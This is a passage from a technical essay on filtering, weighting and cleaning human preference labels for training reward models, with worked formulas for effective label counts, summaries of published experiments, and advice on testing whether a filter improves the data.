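The more detailed instructions also settled questions on which careful people might disagree. In one example, a user asks what happened on 6 January, and the answer describes a presidential election in Ukraine. The instructions classify this answer as safe because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. A worker who thought false political information was harmful would have lost marks. Marking that worker down is correct if the developer wants to apply its own definition of safety, but the labels then aren't evidence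 of what the public considers harmful.

The 90% standard probably didn't apply to the preference rankings. Two workers who each match a researcher on 90% of yes-or-no questions must match each other on at least 80%, since they can differ only where one of them disagrees with the researcher. If their mistakes were independent, they would match on 82%. The workers agreed with one another on 81.7% of the safety labels, but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones. So the project seems to have achieved high agreement on a carefully defined question, while preferences remained as varied as in other projects. The researchers' definition of safety still influenced the harmlessness rankings, because workers had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one.

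The Chinese-language project *Cheems* pushed its annotators to agree on the preferences themselves. Two people labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. If they differed, they discussed the case and settled it by the written guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Serious disputes went to the team delivering the data, then to the operations team, and finally to the algorithm's developers. Each later stage could reject labels that an earlier one had approved.

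When nearly everyone agrees about a pair, it makes no difference who decides. The developers decide the pairs that neither discussion nor the guidelines could settle, and taste is likely to matter most in those. Even if these are only 5% of the labels, they could all lean in the same direction. A company that wants one consistent standard may accept this, but it fits less well with the project's stated aim of testing whether reward models capture human preferences.

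*Cheems* did leave some disagreement in place. Different people compared overlapping sets of three responses, and when their choices formed a cycle, *Cheems* recorded the responses in it as tied. This handles a disputed pair more honestly than asking a developer to pick the winner. About a fifth of the human judgements conflicted with the final rankings.

Developers can also favour expert agreement after collecting the labels. Stiennon and colleagues worked out how confident each worker had to be for their labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. They then chose between reward models using only labels above that level, so a model was more likely to be chosen if it predicted labels the researchers were likely to agree with. Some of this filtering is harmless, because people are usually more confident about easy pairs. But a worker whose taste differed from the researchers'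 would need to be more confident than others for a label to be kept, and the pairs they disagreed on could drop out of the test.

### When expert agreement is a good standard

Comparing labels with an outside standard is the most direct way to find a shortcut that most workers share. OpenAI would have had much less reason to question its first summarisation workers' preference for copied sentences if the researchers had not made comparisons themselves.

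Experts can also notice things that most people miss. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a larger number of crowdworkers judged 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The experts agreed with one another (median weighted kappa of 0.58) much more than the crowdworkers did. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. When several people judge a conversation, however, a single careless answer is enough to count it in that 48%.

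The experts had high agreement with each other when they could point to something in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) or a question that encouraged the person to continue (0.69). They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). A developer could hold workers to the experts' answers on the first kind of question and allow more disagreement on the second.

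The crowd did far worse in *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025). Ten trained students acted as experts and judged whether YouTube videos were harmful, and three Mechanical Turk workers also judged each video. The workers' majority verdicts predicted the students' verdicts barely better than chance, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The workers also agreed poorly with one another, with an alpha of 0.21. Half of them finished 25 videos in about 18 minutes or less, or under 45 seconds per video, so many were probably rushing.

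Part of the gap may still come from the definition of harm. The students had trained on a list that classified videos of online gameplay as "addictive harm" and exaggerated titles as "clickbait harm". Someone without that training could watch a whole gameplay video carefully and call it harmless. The students knew the project's definition better, which is different from knowing what harms people.

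*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert judgement is essential for evaluating AI on subjects such as medicine and finance. Most of the team works at Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgement and so has an interest in that conclusion. But the research the paper cites supports the narrower claim that experts tend to be reliable when a task has regular patterns and verifiable standards, and when they have practised it with feedback. They tend to do badly in areas without these conditions, such as long-range political forecasting.

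A pharmacist can check a drug dose against a reference book, but a psychiatrist who judges a single AI message without ever learning what happened to the user has no comparable check. Removing workers who disagree with experts is therefore much easier to justify when they get doses wrong than when they prefer a warmer reply.

Under what Coyne calls extension, the filter is meant to match the company's taste, so verifiable answers aren't necessary. The filter becomes a problem only if the company later presents the labels as what people in general prefer, or if the labels reproduce the experts' mistakes as well as the policy.

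Goldfarb and colleagues also describe a way to select people without requiring them to reach the same answers. Candidates for their expert panels work through cases, some deliberately ambiguous, and the team assesses how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is. The developers of a preference dataset could similarly ask workers near the cutoff to explain a few of the choices on which they differed from the expert. The assessment would be fairer if the assessor saw the expert's choice only afterward.

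## Choosing between more labels and cleaner labels

Removing a worker also removes every good label that worker supplied. Stiennon and colleagues found that this loss generally outweighed the benefit, since most of their attempts to filter the training data made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

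The team had already screened these workers, so the result applies to a second round of filtering, after the worst workers have been removed. It doesn't show that a developer should keep every worker on an open platform where a third click at random. The team gave no figures for these tests, so the size of the loss is unknown. A rough calculation of how much a noisy label is worth helps explain the result.

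### The effective label count

Suppose careful people would choose response A over response B 54% of the time, and each label records the careful choice with probability a, with errors occurring at random. If a is 0.8, the share of labels for A falls to 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 46%, or 52.4%. The errors shrink the margin above 50% from 4 points to 2.4. In general, they multiply it by 2a − 1, which is 0.6 here.

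The chance variation in the labels hardly changes, because both shares are close to 50%. It falls with the square root of the number of labels. To detect a lean that is only 0.6 times as large, a developer therefore needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. For N labels of accuracy a, the number of error-free labels that would carry the same information is:

effective label count = N(2a − 1)²

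By this formula, 10,000 labels count as 6,400 at 90% accuracy, 3,600 at 80%, 1,600 at 70% and none at 50%. A label at 80% accuracy is worth 2.25 times as much as one at 70%, so a developer could pay up to 2.25 times the price.

The formula is an approximation for close pairs. Errors remove more information when the preference is strong. At a reward gap of 2, the 10,000 labels at 80% accuracy would be worth only about 1,900 error-free labels for estimating the size of the gap.

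If a dataset mixes labels of different accuracy and counts them equally, the effective count is the sum of 2a − 1 over all labels, squared and then divided by the number of labels, where a is a label's accuracy. Adding 5,000 labels at 70% to the 10,000 at 80% gives an effective count of (10,000 × 0.6 + 5,000 × 0.4)² / 15,000, or about 4,270. The table shows other additions.

| Dataset | All labels count equally | Labels weighted by reliability |
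|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at 80% | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Plus 5,000 at 70% | 4,270 | 4,400 |
| Plus 5,000 at 65% | 3,750 | 4,050 |
| Plus 5,000 at 60% | 3,270 | 3,800 |
| Plus 5,000 random clicks | 2,400 | 3,600 |

With equal weights, adding the 60% labels makes the dataset worse, even though each is more likely to be right than wrong. They lower the average accuracy by more than the extra labels make up for.

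The same formula gives the break-even accuracy for adding labels. If e is the value of 2a − 1 in the existing set and f is its value in a small addition of m labels, the effective count changes by about m(2ef − e²). This is positive only if f is more than half of e, so the break-even accuracy is always halfway between 50% and the accuracy of the existing labels. For a set at 80% accuracy, e is 0.6, so f has to exceed 0.3, which means the added labels must be more than 65% accurate.

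A worker who is 80% accurate when reading the pairs, but clicks at random on half of them, is 65% accurate overall. Removing that worker would make almost no difference. It is worth removing someone who clicks at random on every pair, but not someone who is careless on a quarter of them.

This probably explains much of what Stiennon and colleagues found. If workers and researchers make their mistakes independently, a worker's agreement rate exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to that worker's 2a − 1. The average agreement rate in the training data was 73%, so the break-even rate was about 61.5%. The least proficient workers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time even on the hardest comparisons, so they were probably all worth keeping.

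The differences may also have been too small to detect. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. If accuracy depends on the effective count in the same way, a drop from 3,600 to 3,270 would lower it by about 0.15 points.

### Weighting labels instead of removing them

A developer can keep weak labels but multiply each one's loss by a smaller weight during training. The best weight is proportional to 2a − 1, so a 60% label gets a third of the weight of an 80% label. The effective counts of the two groups then add up to 3,600 + 200 = 3,800, which is higher than the count from removing the 60% labels (3,600) or weighting all labels equally (3,270).

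The weights can come from the methods that estimate each worker's reliability, and they don't need to be exact. Giving the 60% labels half the weight of the others, instead of a third, still yields about 3,760. This helps because reliability estimates based on a few dozen labels are very uncertain.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each label without estimating anyone's reliability. They trained a reward model on a large mixed dataset and calculated how a slight change in each label's weight would alter the model's loss on a small trusted set. They raised the weights of labels that reduced this loss, lowered the others, and repeated the process.

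In one test, they trained on about 155,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, with a trusted set that covered mathematics, science and coding. On new comparisons in those subjects, the weighted model had a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that dropped some labels and about 0.68 for equal weighting. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69. When the selection methods kept only a small share of the labels, those labels leaned towards longer responses, which may have taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

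Part of that gain came from giving more weight to science questions, which has nothing to do with label errors. Two other tests are more relevant to bad workers. When the team mixed in labels from suspected bots, ordinary training got worse, especially if bots supplied a large share, and weighting restored performance in almost every case. The team also added 110,000 labels from an AI model to 45,000 human ones. With equal weights, the mixture was no better than the human labels alone, but with learned weights it was the best of all. The 60% labels in the table follow the same pattern.

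Driss and colleagues also asked how best to use a limited supply of trusted comparisons. At every budget they tried, using 250 of them to set the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them. But the weights then depend on the tastes of whoever labelled the trusted set. If that was an expert who likes short answers, workers who prefer detail could end up with weights near zero, which has almost the same effect as removing them.

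### Three votes on one pair or one vote on three

A developer with the budget for three more labels can collect all three on one pair and take the majority choice, or collect one label on each of three pairs. If each label is 80% accurate, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, which gives it an effective count of (2 × 0.896 − 1)², or 0.63. Three single labels on separate pairs have a higher effective count of 3 × (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 1.08.

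If new pairs cost nothing, labeling separate pairs gives more information at any accuracy. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the 0.63 only slightly, to 0.66. At 80% accuracy, majority voting is a better use of money only if preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. That could happen if a specialist has to write each prompt, but a model can usually produce two more responses very cheaply.

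Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three workers' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Workers also agreed with one another 72% of the time. If everyone made independent mistakes, these figures would imply an accuracy of about 83% and predict 78% agreement with the researchers after voting, close to the measured 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible.

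Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where each label has to be right, and for estimating workers' reliability. A developer can therefore collect several labels for each item in a small shared pool and one label for every other item.

### Noise and over-optimisation

The effective count accounts for noise only as lost information, but noise can do further harm when a developer trains another model against the reward model's scores. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the second model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

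Over-optimisation can happen even when workers label carefully. Stiennon and colleagues found this with an earlier reward model trained on their screened workers' labels. Training the summariser lightly against that model improved the summaries, but training it harder made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

To test the effect of label noise, Dubois and colleagues used AI models to simulate workers, reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels at random, and trained a reward model on each version. They then had a language model write many responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With no labels reversed, the chosen responses kept improving as the number of candidates grew. A reversal rate of 25% was the lowest tested at which they improved and then got worse.

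Reversing 25% of labels has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin tosses, because half of the tosses match the original label. Either change cuts the effective number of labels to a quarter. The experiment varied the noise but not the number of labels, so it doesn't show whether four times as many noisy labels would have prevented the problem.

Another result from the project supports cleaner labels. The team trained models by reinforcement learning on different sets of labels and had people compare their outputs with those of a fixed OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of these comparisons. The model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, and the one trained on more consistent labels from GPT-4 won 50%.

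Real human labels gave 55%, even though a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The people who judged the finished models came from the same group that supplied the human labels, which favours the model trained on their preferences. Even so, the most consistent source of labels may not produce the model people like best.

A reward model's test accuracy may barely reflect this kind of damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed labels in Anthropic's early preference dataset and trained two reward models on it. Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between the better and the worse response halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher,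 and random errors shrink the gap long before they reverse that order.

Wu then used each reward model to choose among up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen response improved on a random pick. With 50% reversed, it did not improve at all, yet the scores from the model trained on those labels kept rising with the number of responses. That model's scores had also become more closely related to response length.

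### Cleaning a finished dataset

Developers often buy or download datasets with no record of who supplied each label, so they can't remove workers and have to look for suspicious labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight highly ranked reward models to judge the pairs in Anthropic's early dataset. On about 26% of pairs, at most three models agreed with the recorded human choice, and on 7% none did. In one pair where none agreed, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The recorded choice advises talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected response suggests a bed and toys.

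A careful worker can still disagree with all eight models, so the team had three people re-examine 160 of the pairs and explain their judgements. When these people and all eight models disagreed with a label, the most common cause was a plain mistake (64%). Other disputed pairs involved matters of taste, or two responses that were both harmful or irrelevant.

Yeh and colleagues treated each cause differently. They reversed the labels that all eight models rejected, kept the pairs that seemed to be matters of taste, and removed harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, because both responses in these pairs were often bad. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with a model trained on the original data. Two equally good models would each score above 50% on this measure if any comparisons were tied, so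 the improvement is smaller than the figure suggests.

The team also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But the team tested each model on that model's version of the data, and cleaning had removed many of the disputed pairs from the test set, so some of the increase comes from an easier test.

Later work found that cleaning often makes the trained model's responses worse. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained a language model on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a reward model, and then scored its responses with a separate reward model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average score was lower than with no cleaning.

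The only method that raised the score on all four datasets removed a pair when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. Reversing those labels instead of removing the pairs was much less successful.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early dataset | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
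| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that this method had removed from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. The workers who labelled these pairs weren't to blame for the prompts. Removing such a pair helps no matter who labelled it, but reversing its label leaves the poor prompt in the data and may make a correct label wrong.

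The scores also favour the winning method to some extent. It kept the labels that matched the predictions of most of six reward models, and a seventh reward model then scored the results. If reward models tend to give high scores to the same kinds of answer, the method would do well on this test even if people didn't prefer its answers. GPT-4o also favoured the cleaned versions, but it may favour some of the same kinds of answer. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how many correct labels each method removed.

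The best amount to remove is also unclear from the benchmark. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30%, based on their tests of two methods at four removal rates on each dataset. The best rate fell in that range in five of eight cases when judged by wins and ties, but it was 10% in four of the eight when judged by average score.

### Removing close pairs

Some filters remove pairs with similar responses, whether or not the label is wrong. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a first reward model on all their data and used it to measure the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps in either direction. The filter can therefore keep a label that the first model strongly contradicts.

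The experiments kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs and compared each subset with a random sample of the same size. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers, using the best subset size for each method.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random sample | Best filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% (kept 40%) |
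| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% (kept 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% (kept 50%) |

Choosing the best of several sizes after seeing the results exaggerates the gains a little, but the filter also beat random samples at nearly every size. Llama 2 did as well with a random 40% of the data as with all of it. More labels of the same kind were adding almost nothing, so removing some could do little harm.

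This result doesn't necessarily contradict Stiennon and colleagues' finding that low-confidence labels were worth keeping. They measured how accurately the reward model predicted people's choices, and in Lin and colleagues' experiment the filter barely changed that accuracy either. The filter mainly widened the reward gaps, and the improvement appeared only in the finished model.

The datasets also differed. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half of the pairs with the smallest gaps. If GPT-4's judgement is a fair guide, the labels on the smallest-gap pairs contained almost no useful information. Stiennon and colleagues' low-confidence labels were probably better. They set their confidence cutoff to target 80% agreement with the researchers. If half of all labels passed, the other half must have agreed about 66% of the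 time to give the overall 73%, which is just above the break-even point.

Filtering too far made the results worse again, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which ambiguous labels led to worse reward estimates, and suggests that developers may need to filter them out. The simulation compared levels of ambiguity but didn't test whether a smaller set of clear labels works better than a larger set of ambiguous ones.

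### Training methods that allow for errors

Random errors make a reward model underestimate how strongly people prefer one response. With a true reward gap of 2, people prefer the better response 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the recorded preference is 73%, which fits a gap of only 1. Noise-tolerant losses correct this without removing any labels.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, Robust DPO. If each label has a probability ε of being reversed, then:

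corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model scores response A higher than response B by 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. With ε at 20%, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is the right answer, 80% of labels will be for A and 20% for B, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for an error-free label.

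The correction removes the bias but can't recover the lost information. The two possible losses are now 1.67 apart instead of 1, so each label adds more random variation, and 10,000 labels at 80% accuracy still count as about 3,600. At ε = 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information. The developer also has to know ε, which the formula assumes is the same for every label.

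Training with a symmetric loss does not require knowing ε. A loss is symmetric if its values for a choice and its opposite always add up to the same constant, K. With random errors, the expected loss is (1 − ε) × loss + ε × (K − loss), which equals (1 − 2ε) × loss + εK. If ε is below 50%, the reward model that minimises this also minimises the loss on error-free labels.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends this to errors that depend on which response is better. For example, a worker who always clicks left is wrong exactly when the better response is on the right. The paper proves that such errors are equivalent to a single error rate, averaged over the cases where the better response is on the left and on the right. With shuffled sides, this worker's average error rate is 50%, the same as a random clicker's.

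These methods don't necessarily work better in practice. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, Robust DPO on uncleaned data scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's dataset. Removing disputed pairs improved Robust DPO on all four as well, so cleaning was still useful with the corrected loss.

### Errors that more labels don't fix

More labels can compensate for random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that with N labels, DPO and similar methods can still learn the right preferences if the error rate is below 50% by a margin proportional to √(log N / N). Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 makes this margin nearly eight times smaller. The condition is equivalent to requiring the effective label count, N(2a − 1)², to exceed a multiple of log N. The proof applies to a simplified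 model with clearly separated preferences and a limited amount of training.

Simulations in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) support the same conclusion. Of 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% differed from the choice a noise-free judge would have made, but the results followed nearly the same trend as with clean labels. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend appears.

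If workers make the same mistake, more labels reinforce it in the reward model. Suppose a shortcut leads 60% of workers to choose the worse response to some kind of prompt. One label is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. In OpenAI's first summarisation project, voting strengthened the preference for copied sentences in the same way.

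The effective label count doesn't show whether accuracy is below 50%, because squaring 2a − 1 removes the minus sign. The formula counts 10,000 labels at 40% accuracy as 400 labels, but those 400 favour the wrong answer. Real people can also disagree with the intended answer more often than not. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the programmed reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and the people contradicted the reward 60% and 55% of the time. They may have been judging something the reward didn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked. Whatever the reason, collecting more of the same labels would not teach the robot to earn the programmed reward.

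Shared errors do the most damage on close pairs, where a small bias can decide the choice. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller reward model's preference changed in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. The experiment resembles a shared bias more than ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas workers who can't decide would get about half of them right.

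A filter that selects workers who share the experts' taste reduces random errors but adds a bias the workers share, and buying more labels from them won't correct it. A developer can correct it by recruiting workers with other preferences, or by rewriting the instructions if the workers have misunderstood what a good answer is.

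## Testing whether a filter improved the data

The effective label count predicts when removing workers should help, but it depends on accuracies the developer can only estimate. A more direct test is to train reward models with and without the removed labels and compare them. Removing labels makes the dataset smaller, so the test has to separate the effect of having less data from any gain in quality.

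### Three training sets

The developer trains the same kind of reward model on three datasets: all the labels, the labels the filter keeps, and a random-removal set, which drops as many labels as the filter does but chooses them at random. Comparing the filtered set with the full set shows whether to use the filter. Comparing the random-removal set with the full set shows how much worse the model gets with fewer labels. Comparing the filtered set with the random-removal set shows whether the filter removed worse-than-average labels.

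In the earlier example, a project had 10,000 labels at 80% accuracy and 5,000 less accurate ones. If a filter removed those 5,000, the three training sets would have these effective label counts.

| Accuracy of the 5,000 labels | All labels | Filtered set | Random-removal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4,270 | 3,600 | 2,840 |
| 60% | 3,270 | 3,600 | 2,180 |
| 50% (random clicks) | 2,400 | 3,600 | 1,600 |

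In the first row, the filter finds the weaker labels, but removing them still does harm. A developer who compared the filtered set only with random removal would wrongly adopt this filter. With all three results, the developer can see that keeping these labels and giving them less weight would be better.

The control, which removes labels at random, should otherwise resemble the filter. If the filter removes whole workers, the control should too, as in Fleisig and colleagues' random baseline. If the filter removes mostly coding labels, the control should remove the same number of coding labels. If it doesn't, the comparison also measures the effect of changing the mix of subjects.

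*SAFER* (2025) describes a filter that looks inside a reward model for signs that a preference label works against safety. *SAFER* removed 2% to 10% of about 102,000 pairs, either with this filter or at random, and trained new reward models. Removing 4% at random raised the larger model's score on a chat test from 89.1 to 92.7, while the filter raised it to only 90.9. Random removal doesn't make the remaining labels more accurate, so that rise was probably due to chance. Without the random-removal control, the filter's smaller rise might have looked like evidence that the filter had improved the data.

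On a safety test, the larger model scored 96.5 after the filter removed 4% of pairs, compared with 94.3 after random removal and 94.9 with all the data. The filter also beat random removal at the other four rates, which is much better evidence that it worked as intended.

A filter that works on one dataset may do little on another. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model for evaluating other models' answers, compared filtered subsets with random subsets of the same size. Filtering helped greatly on some datasets and less on others.

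### Fixing the rule in advance

Before training, the developer should write down the filter's cutoff, the test labels, the measure of success and the smallest gain that would justify using the filter. If the developer tries ten cutoffs and reports the best one, its result will partly reflect luck, as do the scores of workers chosen for doing well on a short test.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, made such a prediction when choosing examples of Greek reasoning to train a language model. They expected the 15,607 best-structured examples to beat a random sample of the same size by more than 2 points. Training on the best-structured examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random sample, and training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5. Smaller sets had seemed to work better in earlier versions of their data, but those versions differed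 in more than size.

They also trained one model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some starting values and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A developer who trains only once on each dataset could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of the filter.

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, detecting a true gap g with 90% probability at the usual 5% threshold takes approximately this many runs per dataset:

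runs = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × s / g]²

Detecting a gap of 1 point when the standard deviation is 0.5 points requires about six runs. These results come from fine-tuning a large language model. Reward models may vary less, so the developer should measure the variation on their own data.

Each dataset also needs the same number of training runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but the best of ten runs will usually beat the best of three even if the data are identical. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the expected advantage is about 0.35 points.

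### Test labels that favour the filter

The developer should set the test labels aside before calculating any worker's score, and should use test prompts that don't appear in the training data. The filter must not remove anything from the test set. Otherwise the model trained on filtered data may do better only because the test became easier.

A test can favour a filter, as the validation set used by Stiennon and colleagues shows. They restricted it to confident labels, aiming for 80% agreement with the researchers. If they kept half of all labels and overall agreement was 73%, then they kept about 55% of the labels that matched the researchers' choices, but only 37% of those that didn't.

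That difference can change which model wins. Suppose two reward models choose different responses on 1,000 test pairs, and model A always chooses the response the researchers chose. The workers' labels match model B's choice on 550 of these pairs and model A's on the other 450. After the restriction, about 204 of the labels matching model B and 247 of those matching model A remain, so model A wins.

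This suited Stiennon and colleagues, who wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know what workers prefer. If the team also used the restricted set to test whether filtering the training data helped, the test would have favoured the filters, which would make the filters' poor results more convincing.

### Scoring against three groups

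To avoid relying on one standard, a developer can score the models separately against labels from experts, from all the workers before filtering, and from the removed workers. This requires setting aside some of every worker's labels before running the filter. The table compares the model trained on filtered data with the random-removal model.

| Against experts | Against all workers | Against removed workers | Likely explanation |
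|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Both near 50% | The filter removed random clickers |
| Better | Better | Better | The removed workers were careless but had similar preferences to the others |
| Better | Same or worse | Worse | The filter removed people whose judgement differs from the experts' |
| Worse | Better | Worse | The filter favoured a taste or shortcut that most workers share |
| Same | Same | Same | The removed labels were about as good as the rest, or the test was too small |

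A random clicker's choices are unpredictable, so any reward model should match them about half the time. If a model trained on all the data predicts the removed workers' choices much better than that, those workers were responding to something in the text. They may have had a considered preference or used a shortcut such as judging by length, so the developer still has to read some of the pairs.

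Asking removed workers to explain their choices may not show whether the filter improved the data. Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed the switch in only 18 of 200 trials. In 42 trials, their explanation drew on the response they had rejected.

Accuracy alone can miss a change in taste. In the earlier example where six in ten workers preferred short answers, filtering raised the share of choices for short answers from 60% to 80%. Reward models trained on either dataset would give the short answer the higher score, so they would have the same accuracy on those pairs. Their average losses would differ:

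| Labels used for the test | Trained before filtering | Trained after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| An expert who always chooses the short answer | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The filtered model predicts the expert much better and the workers worse. Removing random clickers widens the model's score gaps, which can also raise the loss against a group that still includes those clickers. But this effect occurs on every kind of pair, whereas a change in taste mainly affects pairs where that taste matters. The developer should therefore calculate the loss separately for each kind of pair.

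Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their reward models agreed with researchers and workers on the same set of summaries. The larger model agreed with researchers 78% of the time, about 6 points more than the smaller model. It agreed with individual workers 71% of the time, about 5 points more, and with the majority of a group of workers 72.5% of the time, about 1.5 points more. The standard errors for the researcher and majority figures were about 4 points, so the test was too small to show whether the larger model's advantage differed between those two comparisons.

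### How many test pairs are enough

When two reward models choose the same response, they are both right or both wrong. Only the pairs on which they differ affect the accuracy gap. If they differ on a share d of pairs, the number of test pairs needed for a gap g to equal two standard errors is approximately:

n = 4d / g²

If the models differ on 10% of pairs, detecting a 1-point gap in accuracy requires 4 × 0.10 / 0.01², or 4,000 pairs. They would differ on 400 of these, with one model right on 220 and the other on 180. The difference is 40, and its standard error is the square root of 400, or 20.

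Even with 4,000 pairs, if the true gap is 1 point, the measured gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because it varies by chance. Raising that to 80% of the time takes about 8,000 pairs.

Wu's results suggest that 10% is realistic. Reversing 10% of the training labels changed a reward model's choice on 11% of test pairs and lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points. With 8,552 test pairs, a statistical test comparing one model from each condition detected the drop in 64% of cases.

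Many filters will have smaller effects. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points of accuracy from doubling their data, so removing a fifth of the labels at random should lower accuracy by only about 0.35 points. If the models still differed on 10% of pairs, detecting that loss at two standard errors would take about 32,000 test pairs. A result of "no difference" on 1,000 pairs is therefore very weak evidence about whether filtering helped.

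The developer can run both reward models on 4,000 unlabelled pairs and send experts only the 400 or so on which the models disagree. At three to five minutes per pair, labelling these takes 20 to 33 hours, instead of 200 to 333 for all 4,000. The experts shouldn't know which model chose which response.

### When accuracy hardly changes

Wu's experiment with reversed labels shows that accuracy can reveal little about label errors. Reversing one-sixth to one-third of the labels halved the reward models' average score gaps, but accuracy fell much less. Wu used 160,800 training pairs and left the test labels unchanged. At each error rate, Wu did five training runs with a small reward model and three with a model 23 times larger.

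The small model's accuracy fell by 2.5 points with 20% of labels reversed, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, at which level it was no better than guessing. The paper describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which fits the small loss at 10%, but at 30% the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had reported that reward models' performance was unaffected until 30–40% of labels were reversed.

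Reversing 10% of labels has the same effect as replacing 20% with random clicks. If Wu's figures carry over, a filter that removed all the random clicks might raise accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a developer could easily reject a good filter after a small test.

A smaller score gap isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score doesn't change which response scores highest. In reinforcement learning, however, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the original model. A developer should therefore put the reward models' scores on the same scale before using them for training. Otherwise, the reward model trained on filtered data may seem better only because its larger scores weakened the effect of the penalty.

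In Wu's test, choosing the best of several responses worked no better than choosing at random when half the labels were reversed. But a reward model trained on the original labels judged the results, so the test shows damage only relative to those labels, including their mistakes. Wu did not train a language model by reinforcement learning or have people judge the chosen responses.

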